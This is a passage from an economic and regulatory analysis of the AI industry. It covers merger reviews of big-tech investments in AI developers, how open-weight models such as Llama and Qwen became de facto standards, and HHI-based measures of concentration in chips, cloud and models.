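The study is good evidence about what the contracts allowed, because the companies had to hand over their documents. It is weaker evidence about effects, because the staff did not measure whether the partnerships had raised prices or kept anyone out of the market. The staff also did not accuse any company of breaking the law. To protect confidential information, they often did not say which partnership had a particular term. Two of the five commissioners dissented from part of the report, including Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman three days later.

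The study also did not cover chip makers such as Nvidia, and it came out before Microsoft lost its exclusivity and before Anthropic agreed to most of the minimum payments described above.

### How the UK's merger regulator tested for control

Merger law applies when one company gains enough control over another, so regulators have had to decide whether investments and supply contracts can amount to control. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has examined this question most fully.

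Under the Enterprise Act 2002, the CMA first asks whether two businesses have "ceased to be distinct". This can happen at three levels of control. The lowest is material influence, the ability to affect a company's policy significantly. The middle level is de facto control, the ability to determine its policy in practice. The highest is a controlling interest, usually more than half the votes. A move to a higher level counts as a new merger.

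The deal must also have a sufficient link to the UK for the CMA to review it. At the time of the 2024 decisions, either the target needed UK turnover above £70 million, or the two businesses together had to supply at least a quarter of some type of product in the UK and the deal had to increase that share. The CMA considers whether a deal is likely to harm competition only after the deal passes both parts of the test.

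| Partnership | Decision | Could the CMA review it as a merger? | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | Yes, and it allowed the deal | Inflection was too weak a competitor for the deal to harm competition |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | No | Anthropic's UK business was too small, and the two did not have a large enough combined share |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | No | Google did not have material influence |
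| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | No | Microsoft had not moved from material influence to de facto control |

In the Inflection case, the CMA decided that a group of employees and their know-how, together with a licence to the technology they had built, could count as part of a business. Microsoft had therefore carried out a merger without buying the company. The CMA allowed the merger because Inflection's chatbot had few UK users and its models put little competitive pressure on Microsoft.

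The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) did not have to decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, because Amazon's investment lacked the required link to the UK. It did decide this for Google, and found that Google's non-voting shares, its financing, and its role in supplying computing power and distributing Claude did not give it material influence over Anthropic's policy. Amazon was also a major cloud supplier to Anthropic, which helped limit Google's power.

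The CMA's inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI took more than a year. The CMA began asking for comments in December 2023, soon after OpenAI's staff had threatened to move to Microsoft. It accepted that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019, but that was too long ago to review. It could therefore review the partnership only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control, and it concluded that Microsoft had not. In January 2025, during the inquiry, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing power and kept only a right of first refusal. This change made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft and strengthened the case against de facto control. The CMA cautioned that its conclusion did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

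Only the Inflection decision assessed the effect on competition, so these decisions are narrower than headlines about regulators "clearing" the partnerships suggest. The Google decision also predates the $121.3 billion minimum, the promised financing with revenue targets and most of the TPU orders, so it is dated evidence of Google's influence today.

### European and American action

The European Union's merger test is harder to meet than the UK's material influence test. A company has to gain the possibility of "decisive influence" over another on a lasting basis. In early 2024 the European Commission looked at Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, and by June it had concluded that Microsoft had not gained control. It then used ordinary competition law, which can apply to a contract even without a merger, to ask Microsoft about the exclusive cloud arrangement.

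The Commission considered Microsoft's deal with Inflection a merger, as the CMA did. Inflection's sales were too small for an automatic EU review, so the Commission needed member states to request one. Seven did, but they withdrew their requests in September 2024 after the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about the gene-sequencing company Illumina, that states could not refer mergers they had no power to review themselves.

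German law has a lower threshold, "competitively significant influence". In November 2023 the Federal Cartel Office found that Microsoft's $1 billion investment of 2019 and its close cooperation with OpenAI probably met it. But OpenAI had no substantial business in Germany at the time of the investment, so the office could not review the deal. It warned that it could look again if Microsoft increased its influence over OpenAI, which by 2023 had many German users. In November 2024 the office found, for similar reasons, that it could not review Microsoft's deal with Inflection either.

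The US Clayton Act forbids purchases of shares or assets that may substantially reduce competition, even when the buyer gains no control. But companies normally have to notify the government in advance only when they buy voting shares or assets. Amazon and Google can therefore add to their non-voting stakes in Anthropic with less scrutiny, though the government could still sue over a purchase that harmed competition.

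In November 2024, after winning a case over Google's monopoly in search, the US Department of Justice proposed making Google sell its investments in AI companies that might compete with search, including its stake in Anthropic. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would reduce its value and access to capital. In March 2025 the department dropped the proposal because of possible unintended consequences and instead asked for advance notice of future investments.

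Regulators have since paid more attention to the suppliers' power over customers in general. The FTC has been investigating Microsoft's cloud, software and AI businesses since late 2024. In November 2025, the European Commission opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should face the duties that the Digital Markets Act places on "gatekeepers". Such rules could make it easier for AI developers to change suppliers, and regulators can apply them without proving that a minority investor has control.

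### How much the developers depend on their suppliers

OpenAI's history is the best evidence that a developer can become more independent. In 2023 it could hardly operate without Microsoft's servers. By April 2026, Microsoft had given up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing, its right of first refusal, and its exclusive right to distribute OpenAI's models, while Amazon and Oracle had become major suppliers. Microsoft agreed to each change, apparently because it earned more from a growing OpenAI than it could by enforcing the old terms.

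Anthropic has also spread its risk across suppliers. It uses chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia and sells Claude through the three largest clouds, though it still calls Amazon its main cloud provider and training partner. In early 2026 it refused to drop its limits on military use despite pressure from the Pentagon, which is a customer of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. That spring, Google and Amazon agreed to invest more in Anthropic and supply it with more computing power. Zinner likewise notes that the suppliers' contractual rights do not show that any of them has used those rights to apply pressure.

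Having several suppliers helps less when none of them has spare capacity. If SpaceX left, Anthropic could not move $9.3 billion of quarterly computing to Google or Amazon in 90 days unless those companies already had the chips. The large platforms can also better afford a dispute. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that a year of Anthropic's minimum payments equals about 4.1% of Alphabet's revenue, 2.1% of Microsoft's and 1.5% of Amazon's. Smaller suppliers are less able to afford one. For Akamai, a cloud company, the figure is 39%.

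Adding suppliers also replaces dependence on any one of them with dependence on continued sales. AIStockWire classes $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancellable. About $70.7 billion of its commitments falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic has to keep selling to pay these bills, whatever its suppliers want. All the suppliers earn more when Anthropic uses more computing power, so none has a commercial reason to encourage a slower pace.

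Anthropic has enough money for now to disappoint these investors. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and the private sale. If withholding a model cost it 10% of its revenue for a quarter, it would lose about $1.7 billion, less than 1% of those two sums combined. It does not need the $10 billion still available from Google or the $15 billion from Amazon to survive a delay. OpenAI's position is harder to judge because it has not published comparable accounts, but by AIStockWire's count its computing contracts are larger than Anthropic's.

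## How openly released models become standards

A developer that releases a model with open weights can influence companies it has never negotiated with, if they build on that model. Others can download, run and modify open weights, subject to a licence. If enough people build on the same model, its design can become a de facto standard, which most people follow even though no official body has adopted it.

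### From one release to a standard

The process usually has four steps:

1. A developer publishes a model that is good enough, and small enough, for many people to use.
2. Others build on it. They fine-tune it (train it further on their own data), write software to run it, convert it into file formats that suit ordinary computers, and speed it up on particular chips.
3. Switching becomes costly, because a company that has adapted and tested one model would have to repeat the work for another.
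4. Developers of later models copy the design so that their users can keep the existing tools.

Suppose switching to a newer model would cost a company $50,000 and save it $5,000 a month. The company would need ten months to recover the cost, and it might not switch because an even better model could be out by then. If the newer model works with the company's existing tools and switching costs only $10,000, the company recovers the cost in two months. When other developers copy a model's design, companies can therefore leave the original developer more easily, but the shared tools become harder to abandon.

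That developer, the standard's sponsor, often earns nothing directly from downloads but may profit from complements, which are products that people use together with the model. Alibaba and Amazon rent out computing power and Nvidia sells chips, so a free model gives their customers a reason to buy more. Outsiders also find faults and write faster software, and the sponsor can use their work. New recruits already know its tools. Chip designers and toolmakers plan around the sponsor's technical choices, which gives it influence over interfaces it does not own.

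After releasing a model, the sponsor still sets the licence terms and decides whether and when to publish the next version. It can also withhold the training data, so that others can modify the model but cannot rebuild it. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that models with available training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in 2022 and about 39% by 2025.

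### Llama as a common base

Meta gave the first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and its weights leaked online about a week later. Within days, the programmer Georgi Gerganov wrote llama.cpp, which runs the model on an ordinary laptop. Meta released Llama 2 in July, free for most commercial uses, and toolmakers generally made their software work with Llama before other models.

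Other developers then copied Llama's design. Alibaba and DeepSeek acknowledged in technical reports that they had based early language models on it. In November 2023 the Chinese start-up 01.AI released Yi, a model with Llama's architecture but different names for a few components. A developer pointed out that the new names would stop tools built for Llama from working with Yi, and 01.AI agreed to change them back.

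In an open letter in July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1, Zuckerberg argued that giving models away costs Meta little because it does not depend on selling access to them. He also wanted to avoid relying on a competitor's AI the way Meta's apps rely on Apple's phones, where Apple sets the rules. According to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’*, he said that Meta's models would have to be open "generation after generation" to become the industry standard.

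Meta kept some control over Llama 2 through its licence. The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that maintains a widely used definition of open source, objected in 2023 that the model was not open source because Meta restricted its use. Fortune (2023) reported that companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission to use Llama 2, and that nobody could use it to improve a competing language model.

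Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) kept the size limit. A company needs permission, which Meta can refuse for any reason, if it and its affiliates had more than 700 million users in the month before a version's release. A start-up that passes that number later can keep using that version, but would need permission for the next one. The rule therefore affects very few companies, but these include Google and Apple, which could most easily have used Llama to strengthen platforms that compete with Meta's.

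Meta dropped its ban on using Llama to improve other models with Llama 3.1, as *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024) records. The new licence instead requires anyone who distributes a model trained with Llama or its output to begin the model's name with "Llama". Compliance has been loose. For example, DeepSeek put its own name first in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which people downloaded 4.6 million times.

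Users lose their Llama 4 licence if they sue Meta for intellectual property infringement over the model, and Meta can end the licence if they break its terms. Users who do neither can keep Llama 4 even if Meta stops making Llama models.

### Meta closes its models, then reopens some

Meta's commitment to openness lasted less than two years. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, the first model from its new lab, and kept the weights private. Quartz reported that Meta hoped to open later versions. When VentureBeat asked about Llama's future, a spokesperson said only that the current models would stay available.

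Meta partly reversed course that summer. On 10 August it released Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a personal computer, under a permissive licence. On 15 October it published the weights of a much larger model, Muse Spark Open, but it has kept its more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). The licence for Muse Spark Open has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free, which implies that some cannot.

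In another essay, published with the August release, Zuckerberg warned against letting a few people, businesses or governments control superintelligence, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). With his majority of Meta's votes, he could close the company's models and reopen them without the agreement of anyone else, including the thousands of developers who had built on Llama.

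He also defended distillation, which means training one model on another's output, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". In 2023, when Meta led in open models, it had forbidden people to do this with Llama 2. By 2026 it was behind its rivals and had more to gain by learning from them.

The tools developed around Llama are still in use even though Meta has lost its lead in open models. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists seven existing software packages, including llama.cpp, that can run the new model on chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia. Toolmakers once adapted their software to Llama, but Meta now has to make its models work with software that also runs its competitors' models.

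### Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi

Chinese developers took the lead in open models while Meta was faltering. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) gives the most detailed account. It tracks about 1,500 open language models released since ChatGPT, using Hugging Face's download counts and records of which models people had adapted from others, as well as data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models.

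| Measure | Leader | Llama |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total downloads to March 2026 | Qwen, 942.1 million | 476.0 million |
| Share of new derivative models, February 2026 | Qwen, 69% | 11% |
| Share of text processed by the most popular open models on OpenRouter, January 2026 | DeepSeek, 31.1% | None in the top ten |

Alibaba's Qwen models come in many sizes, including very small ones. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads as all the models from six other developers combined, including OpenAI and Nvidia. Alibaba published Qwen3 under a standard software licence with no limit on the size of the user's company, so developers who switched from Llama also got simpler terms.

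DeepSeek is strongest among models above 250 billion parameters, with 47% of downloads. Its architecture has also become one for other developers to copy, as Llama's had been. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, gave its Kimi K2 model an architecture close to DeepSeek's, which made Kimi K2 easier to run with existing software. A later version, Kimi K2.5, had 11.7 million downloads by 23 May 2026, the fifth most of any model above 250 billion parameters.

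Western companies also released open models in 2026, including Mistral's Large 4 and Amazon's Ergo, but both are too new to appear in these counts. Amazon can profit from Ergo by selling the computing power it runs on. Mistral is much smaller and has no cloud business on Amazon's scale. Its models led this field in December 2023, when they were the base for 57% of new derivatives, but they have since lost that lead.

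The three measures in the table also show how firmly users are tied to a model. On OpenRouter, users can switch models by changing little more than a name in a line of code. Meta's share there fell from 37.4% to zero in seven months. DeepSeek's fell from 75.6% to 31.1% over roughly the next seven months, while a new model from the phone maker Xiaomi reached 27.2% within weeks of its release. Developers who fine-tune models switch more slowly. Llama still accounted for about a tenth of new derivatives in early 2026, although Meta had released few open models in the previous year. Adapting a model therefore makes switching harder, but not hard enough for Llama to have kept its lead.

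### What download counts miss

A download shows that someone fetched a file, not that they used it. Lambert and Brand count every request for a model's files, so a program that fetches the same model each night adds a download each time, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to millions of people adds only one. They do not count downloads from other sites, such as China's ModelScope.

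Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face, used the company's internal records from June 2020 to August 2025 to remove some of this noise. They counted at most one download of each model per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 851,000 models. For many of their estimates, they also ignored downloads of models more than a year old, because automated software keeps fetching old models that hardly anyone uses.

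In one study of models created in the year to August 2025, Chinese organizations had 17.1% of downloads, American organizations had 15.8%, and individuals with no stated affiliation had 33.8%. The Chinese share is much larger in Lambert and Brand's data, where Chinese developers had about 56% of all downloads by March 2026.

The two studies mostly measure different things. Longpre and colleagues include models for images, speech and other tasks, while Lambert and Brand count only language models from prominent developers. Longpre and colleagues also credit a repackaged copy of a model to whoever repackaged it, even if Alibaba or Meta trained the original. Lambert and Brand's figures cover another seven months, during which Qwen grew quickly. Both studies found that Chinese developers had overtaken American ones by the summer of 2025.

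Groups that repackage models to run on ordinary machines also have some influence. Three of them accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads. Most people cannot run a very large model in its original form, so these groups help decide which models people can use.

Raw totals also favour small, old models. To correct for this, Lambert and Brand divide a model's downloads by those of the tenth-ranked model of similar size at the same age:

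relative adoption = D(t) / C₁₀(t),

where D(t) is the model's downloads t days after release and C₁₀(t) is the tenth-highest total at that age. A score above 1 means that the model is ahead of this benchmark. Kimi K2.5 rose from 1.6 after a week to 9.6 after 90 days. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, an American model, scored above 20 after six months, so a newcomer with a well-known name can still attract many users quickly.

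*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined scientific papers from 2026 that used models from a single family. It found that 44.0% used an open-weight family, including 22.0% that used Qwen. Only 0.7% used OpenAI's GPT-OSS, despite its many downloads. Papers take months to write and scientists are not typical users, but a paper at least shows that someone used the model.

These measures don't compare the revenue of open and closed models. Longpre and colleagues cite research by Nagle and Yue in which closed models had 80% of usage and 95% of revenue. An open model can become the standard among people who run their own models even if most paying customers use closed ones.

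### Standards that companies gave to foundations

Some companies have handed software and protocols to a foundation, going further than they have with models. Meta created PyTorch, the software that most AI researchers use to build and train models. In 2022 it passed PyTorch to a new foundation within the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects. AMD, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia joined Meta on the new foundation's board.

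Anthropic did something similar with the Model Context Protocol, which it introduced in November 2024 as a common way to connect AI models to outside tools and data. Without a common protocol, connecting 10 AI applications to 100 tools could take 1,000 separate connectors. With one, each application and tool has to support the protocol only once, for a total of 110. The protocol is worth more to Anthropic if its rivals use it too, and OpenAI adopted it in March 2025. That December, Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block and which is also part of the Linux Foundation.

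Meta and Anthropic gave up some formal control through these transfers. Meta can no longer decide alone who may use PyTorch's name or how the foundation spends its money, and Anthropic cannot change the protocol's terms to exclude OpenAI. Rivals are more willing to build on both projects because they have less reason to fear being shut out later.

Meta and Anthropic kept much of their practical control over PyTorch and the Model Context Protocol after foundations took over the projects. Maintainers, the engineers who approve changes, run both projects day to day. At the time of the transfers, many of PyTorch's maintainers worked for Meta, and the leading maintainers of the Model Context Protocol worked for Anthropic. A company that pays more engineers to work on a project can do more to shape it.

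Meta's influence on PyTorch is still visible. On the day Meta released Muse Spark Open, PyTorch's website carried *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), which announced PyTorch tools for running the model quickly and training it further. Other companies' models can also use these tools, so the tools give Meta a head start more than they block rivals. That advantage lasts only as long as Meta keeps paying for the work.

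PyTorch's website now also lists projects that began elsewhere, including vLLM, a program for serving models to many users, and Safetensors, a file format for weights. If Alibaba stopped publishing Qwen, these tools would still work with whatever model people chose next.

A foundation could do much less with a model than with shared software. Volunteers and rival companies can maintain software together, but someone has to pay for a model's next training run. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek have all published weights, but none has given a foundation the right to decide what it trains or releases next.

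### Whether openness spreads power

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in a 2023 paper, *Open (for Business)*, that "open" AI can strengthen the largest technology companies. Open-source software spread power because a programmer with a laptop could change it and build on it. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2023), they write that AI systems need expensive and specialized resources, most of which belong to a handful of big technology firms. Publishing a model's weights does not give others access to the data centres or the data. The company that releases the model gets free improvements, and developers learn to work in ways that suit its products.

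They also argue that companies use the language of openness to resist regulation. Zuckerberg's essay fits that claim. BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reports that he called for lower US barriers to open models so that American companies could compete with Chinese ones. Lower barriers would help Meta, but also its smaller American competitors.

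They object only to shallow openness. A report from the AI Now Institute, which Whittaker co-founded and West helps to lead, calls "meaningful openness" a challenge to concentrated power. Chatham House, a British policy institute, published the stronger claim that only wider access to AI can reduce the concentration of power. That goes too far, since competition law and public ownership of computing power could also do so.

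The best reply to Widder and colleagues is that users can leave. A cloud company can cut off a customer, and the maker of a closed model can raise its price or withdraw it, but someone with a copy of the weights can continue without either company's permission. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of people who discuss open models on the forum r/LocalLLaMA, found that they used these models for local control and reliability. It also found that fragmented software was hard to learn and that closed models performed better in some areas, so leaving takes skill and often means accepting worse performance.

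Llama's decline is good evidence that an open standard does not give its sponsor a firm hold on developers. After 2024, most moved to Qwen and DeepSeek, using tools developed around Llama, and Meta could not stop them.

Many users of open models moved from one platform company to another, Alibaba, which in 2024 also bought a big stake in Moonshot, the maker of Kimi. Those who chose DeepSeek depend on its founder. Unlike users of a single closed model, users of open models can choose among these sponsors and play them off against each other. But they still depend on some rich company or person to pay for the next model. They can keep using an old copy, but it falls further behind with each new release.

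Openness therefore spreads power over how people use existing models much more than power over what companies build next. Widder and colleagues' argument is strongest on what companies build next, and the history of Llama does not refute it.

Publishing weights also takes power away from everyone who controls the developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that nobody can recall every copy of a published model. Sites such as Hugging Face can remove it, which stops many casual users, but determined people can find it elsewhere. The developer can issue a safer version but cannot make anyone install it. If a company discovers that a closed model is dangerous, its chief executive or board can withdraw it the same day, but replacing the directors or even the founder would not get published weights back.

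## How concentrated the market is

How concentrated the AI market is depends on which layer one measures. Dozens of organizations publish AI models, but only a handful are developers at the frontier. There are a few large cloud companies, and one company manufactures the chips that nearly all the organizations publishing models depend on.

### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of companies' percentage market shares. Suppose four companies have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market. The HHI is then

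40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 3,000.

A monopoly has an HHI of 10,000, and a market split equally among a hundred companies has an HHI of 100. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score. In this example, that number is about 3.3.

If the two smallest companies merged, the HHI would rise by 2 × 20 × 10 = 400. US authorities presume a merger between competitors is unlawful if it raises the HHI by more than 100 and either leaves the index above 1,800 or gives the merged company more than 30% of the market, as JD Supra's *What You Need to Know* explains. These thresholds come from guidelines issued in 2023. The 2010 guidelines used an HHI of 2,500 and a rise of 200, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024).

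The presumption covers only mergers, so a company that pushes concentration past 1,800 by winning customers does not trigger it. The 2023 guidelines also gave the authorities new grounds for challenging platform companies and series of small acquisitions. But Snyder (2026), in *The 2023 Merger Guidelines and High-Tech Merger Enforcement*, describes their effect on technology deals as "a null result".

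### Chips and their manufacture

At the end of 2025, Nvidia's designs provided over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. That figure covers chips installed over several years, so it is a poor guide to current sales. The total computing power of Google's TPU chip shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and Nvidia's share may have fallen since the end of 2025.

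Taiwan's TSMC manufactures nearly all leading-edge AI chips, including those that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design. The main exception is Huawei, which has a separate manufacturing chain because of US export controls and accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, and on three makers of high-bandwidth memory.

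TSMC had 72.5% of the revenue from making chips to order in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Samsung came next with 5.9%. These figures include chips for phones and televisions, so they understate TSMC's position in AI. Zeng (2026), in *Foundry 2.0*, expects TSMC to have 44% this year of a broader market that includes companies making chips for themselves.

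### Cloud computing and the ownership of AI chips

Amazon had 26% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. These figures come from the market research firm Synergy Research Group and cover all cloud infrastructure, not just AI (Haranas, *Cloud Market Share Q3*, 2026). The three companies' combined share rose from 61% in 2023 to 63% in 2025 (Synergy Research Group, *Cloud Market Share Trends*, 2025) and is now back at about 61%.

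SpaceX (3%) and Anthropic (2%) entered Synergy's top ten for the first time. SpaceX owns large data centres, while Anthropic rents most of its hardware from companies ranked above it. Anthropic is therefore another seller of computing services, but not much of an alternative to the big three.

Ownership of AI chips is becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds around a quarter of the computing power sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*.

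These estimates combine company disclosures with analysts' guesses and leave out chips smuggled into China. They also count rented chips under the company that owns them, not the one that uses them, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains. Many of the chips counted under Amazon and Microsoft therefore run models for Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Business spending on models

The figures for business spending conflict, and several come from investors in the developers. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, surveyed businesses in mid-2025 and estimated that Anthropic had 32% of their model use, OpenAI 25%, Google 20% and Meta 9% (Menlo Ventures, 2025). OpenAI's share had been 50% at the end of 2023. By late 2025 the firm put Anthropic at 40% of spending and OpenAI at 27%, according to Briefly's *While Google and OpenAI battle for model dominance, Anthropic is quietly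 winning*.

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), an investor in OpenAI, got a very different result from its own survey. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* gives OpenAI about 56% of spending, though it also shows Anthropic gaining quickly. In each survey, the top-ranked company was one that the survey's sponsor had invested in. Different samples and definitions may explain some of the gap, since Menlo's shares count only spending on models running in live products.

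The 2025 shares may also be out of date, because the market has changed so much. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), another investor survey, estimates that business spending on AI reached $177 billion this year, more than four times the total a year earlier.

Payment records are better evidence of what businesses buy than surveys are. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that Ramp, which provides company credit cards, tracks payments by more than 85,000 American businesses. In August, *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) reported that Ramp's data showed a shift back towards OpenAI. But Ramp's customers are not a random sample of businesses, and a business that uses Claude through Amazon's cloud may appear only as a customer of Amazon. The AI developers' financial accounts would settle how much businesses buy from each, but OpenAI has not published any comparable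 to Anthropic's.

### Consumer chatbots and the frontier

Consumer chatbot companies publish user totals rather than comparable market shares. OpenAI serves around one billion people, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and Google's Gemini app reached the same number by October 2026. These totals show that OpenAI has at least one rival of similar reach. They can't be used to calculate a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of market concentration, because many people use both products and someone who asks one question a month counts as much as someone who uses a chatbot all day.

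Nobody publishes reliable figures for the computing power used for training alone. The nearest substitute is Epoch AI's estimate of how much each of five leading developers used in December 2025 for research, training and serving customers. By that estimate, OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's lab 1.00 million and xAI 0.62 million.

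OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind is uncertain, because DeepMind's true figure could be from 1.0 million to 2.5 million. OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures could change by 10% to 25% depending on how one counts the computing power that cloud companies use to sell those developers' models, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. The data leave out Chinese developers.

The shares above imply the following HHIs. Where only the leading companies' shares are known, the score is a minimum.

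| Layer | Largest share | HHI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI chip design, end of 2025 | Nvidia, over 66% | At least 4,350 |
| Making chips to order, second quarter of 2026 | TSMC, 72.5% | About 5,350 |
| Cloud infrastructure, third quarter of 2026 | Amazon, 26% | About 1,360 |
| Ownership of AI computing power, end of 2025 | Google, about 25% | At least 1,150 |
| Business use of models, mid-2025 (investor survey) | Anthropic, 32% | At least 2,130 |
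| Computing power used by five frontier developers, December 2025 | OpenAI, 28% | About 2,220 |

Chips are by far the most concentrated layer, and no reasonable change of definition would bring their score below 1,800. Even Zeng's 44% share for TSMC contributes 1,936 by itself. The frontier score is less informative, since any five companies of equal size score 2,000. It shows that computing power is fairly evenly divided among the five, but it doesn't measure how far ahead they are of everyone else.

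### Why the market concentrates

*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) argues that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, in which one company can serve the whole market more cheaply than several could. The main reason is that developing a model costs the same however many people use it. Suppose development costs $1 billion a year and serving each customer costs $50. A developer with 10 million customers spends $150 per customer, while one with 50 million spends $70. The larger company could make a profit charging $100, a price at which the smaller one would lose money.

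The advantage of size depends on how large a developer's fixed costs are. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI divided its computing power roughly evenly between research and serving customers in 2025. A larger developer can spread the cost of research over more customers, but the computing power needed to serve them grows with their number. This makes AI less prone to monopoly than ordinary software, where an extra customer costs almost nothing.

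The chip shortage also favours companies that can order years ahead. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026). The total includes energy, leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI, so it overstates what they will spend on computing. Still, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest data centre companies will make $770 billion of capital investments this year. A new developer without a rich backer cannot compete for chips on that scale.

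Companies that already have an audience can reach users more easily. Google can offer Gemini to everyone who uses its search engine, while a start-up has to build its own audience. A model with more customers may also improve faster, because they reveal where it fails and the developer can correct it. The better model then attracts more customers, and their revenue pays for the next one. These advantages could tip the market towards one company, but they have not done so yet. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2025) describes fierce competition among the leading developers but warns that economies of scale could still reduce their number.

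### Falling prices, new leaders and new entrants

The best evidence against lasting dominance is how fast the price of a given capability falls. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs a dollar today will cost about 8 cents in a year and less than a cent in two. But estimates vary greatly by task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study in which costs fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test but only 3.2-fold on another.

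Competitors also catch up quickly. Since January 2026, open models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Models that run on a single consumer graphics card trail by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. A developer that stopped improving its models would therefore soon face cheap or free substitutes.

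The market leader has also changed. By Menlo's figures, OpenAI lost half its share of business use in less than two years, though Ramp's data later showed it recovering. The HHI doesn't capture this kind of competition, because it stays the same when two companies swap market shares. xAI, founded in 2023, was using about a tenth of the five leaders' combined computing power by the end of 2025.

Reaching the frontier is still expensive. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 figure. Joining the leaders gets harder each year, even though following them gets easier. xAI did join them, but with Musk's backing. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, expects many newcomers to the cloud market to struggle to make a profit, and some to merge.

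Falling prices protect customers better than they protect the public from a reckless release, because a few companies still decide when to release the most capable models.

The frontier has room for more developers if they can pay. Epoch AI concluded in May 2026 that most of the world's AI computing power probably goes to users other than the top developers. It also warned that those developers could take a much larger share within a few years, leaving less for anyone trying to catch up.

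### Rivals with the same investors and suppliers

The HHI is calculated as if companies compete independently, but AI developers often share owners. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia each own part of both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic while competing with it. When a customer leaves Gemini for Claude, Google recovers some of the lost profit through its stake, so it has a little less reason to compete for that customer.

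Economists can adjust the HHI for this. Under a method that Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop published in 2000, a stake without any control adds

b × s₁ × s₂

to the index, where b is the fraction owned and s₁ and s₂ are the two companies' percentage market shares. A full merger adds 2 × s₁ × s₂. If computing power stands in for market share, Google DeepMind has 25.8% and Anthropic 19.4% among the five developers. Google's stake then adds 0.134 × 25.8 × 19.4, or about 67 points, while a merger would add about 1,000.

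Shared ownership alone makes a modest difference if Google really has no control. The adjustment doesn't account for a shared supplier's power, which could matter more because a single price rise or delay can affect several rivals at once.

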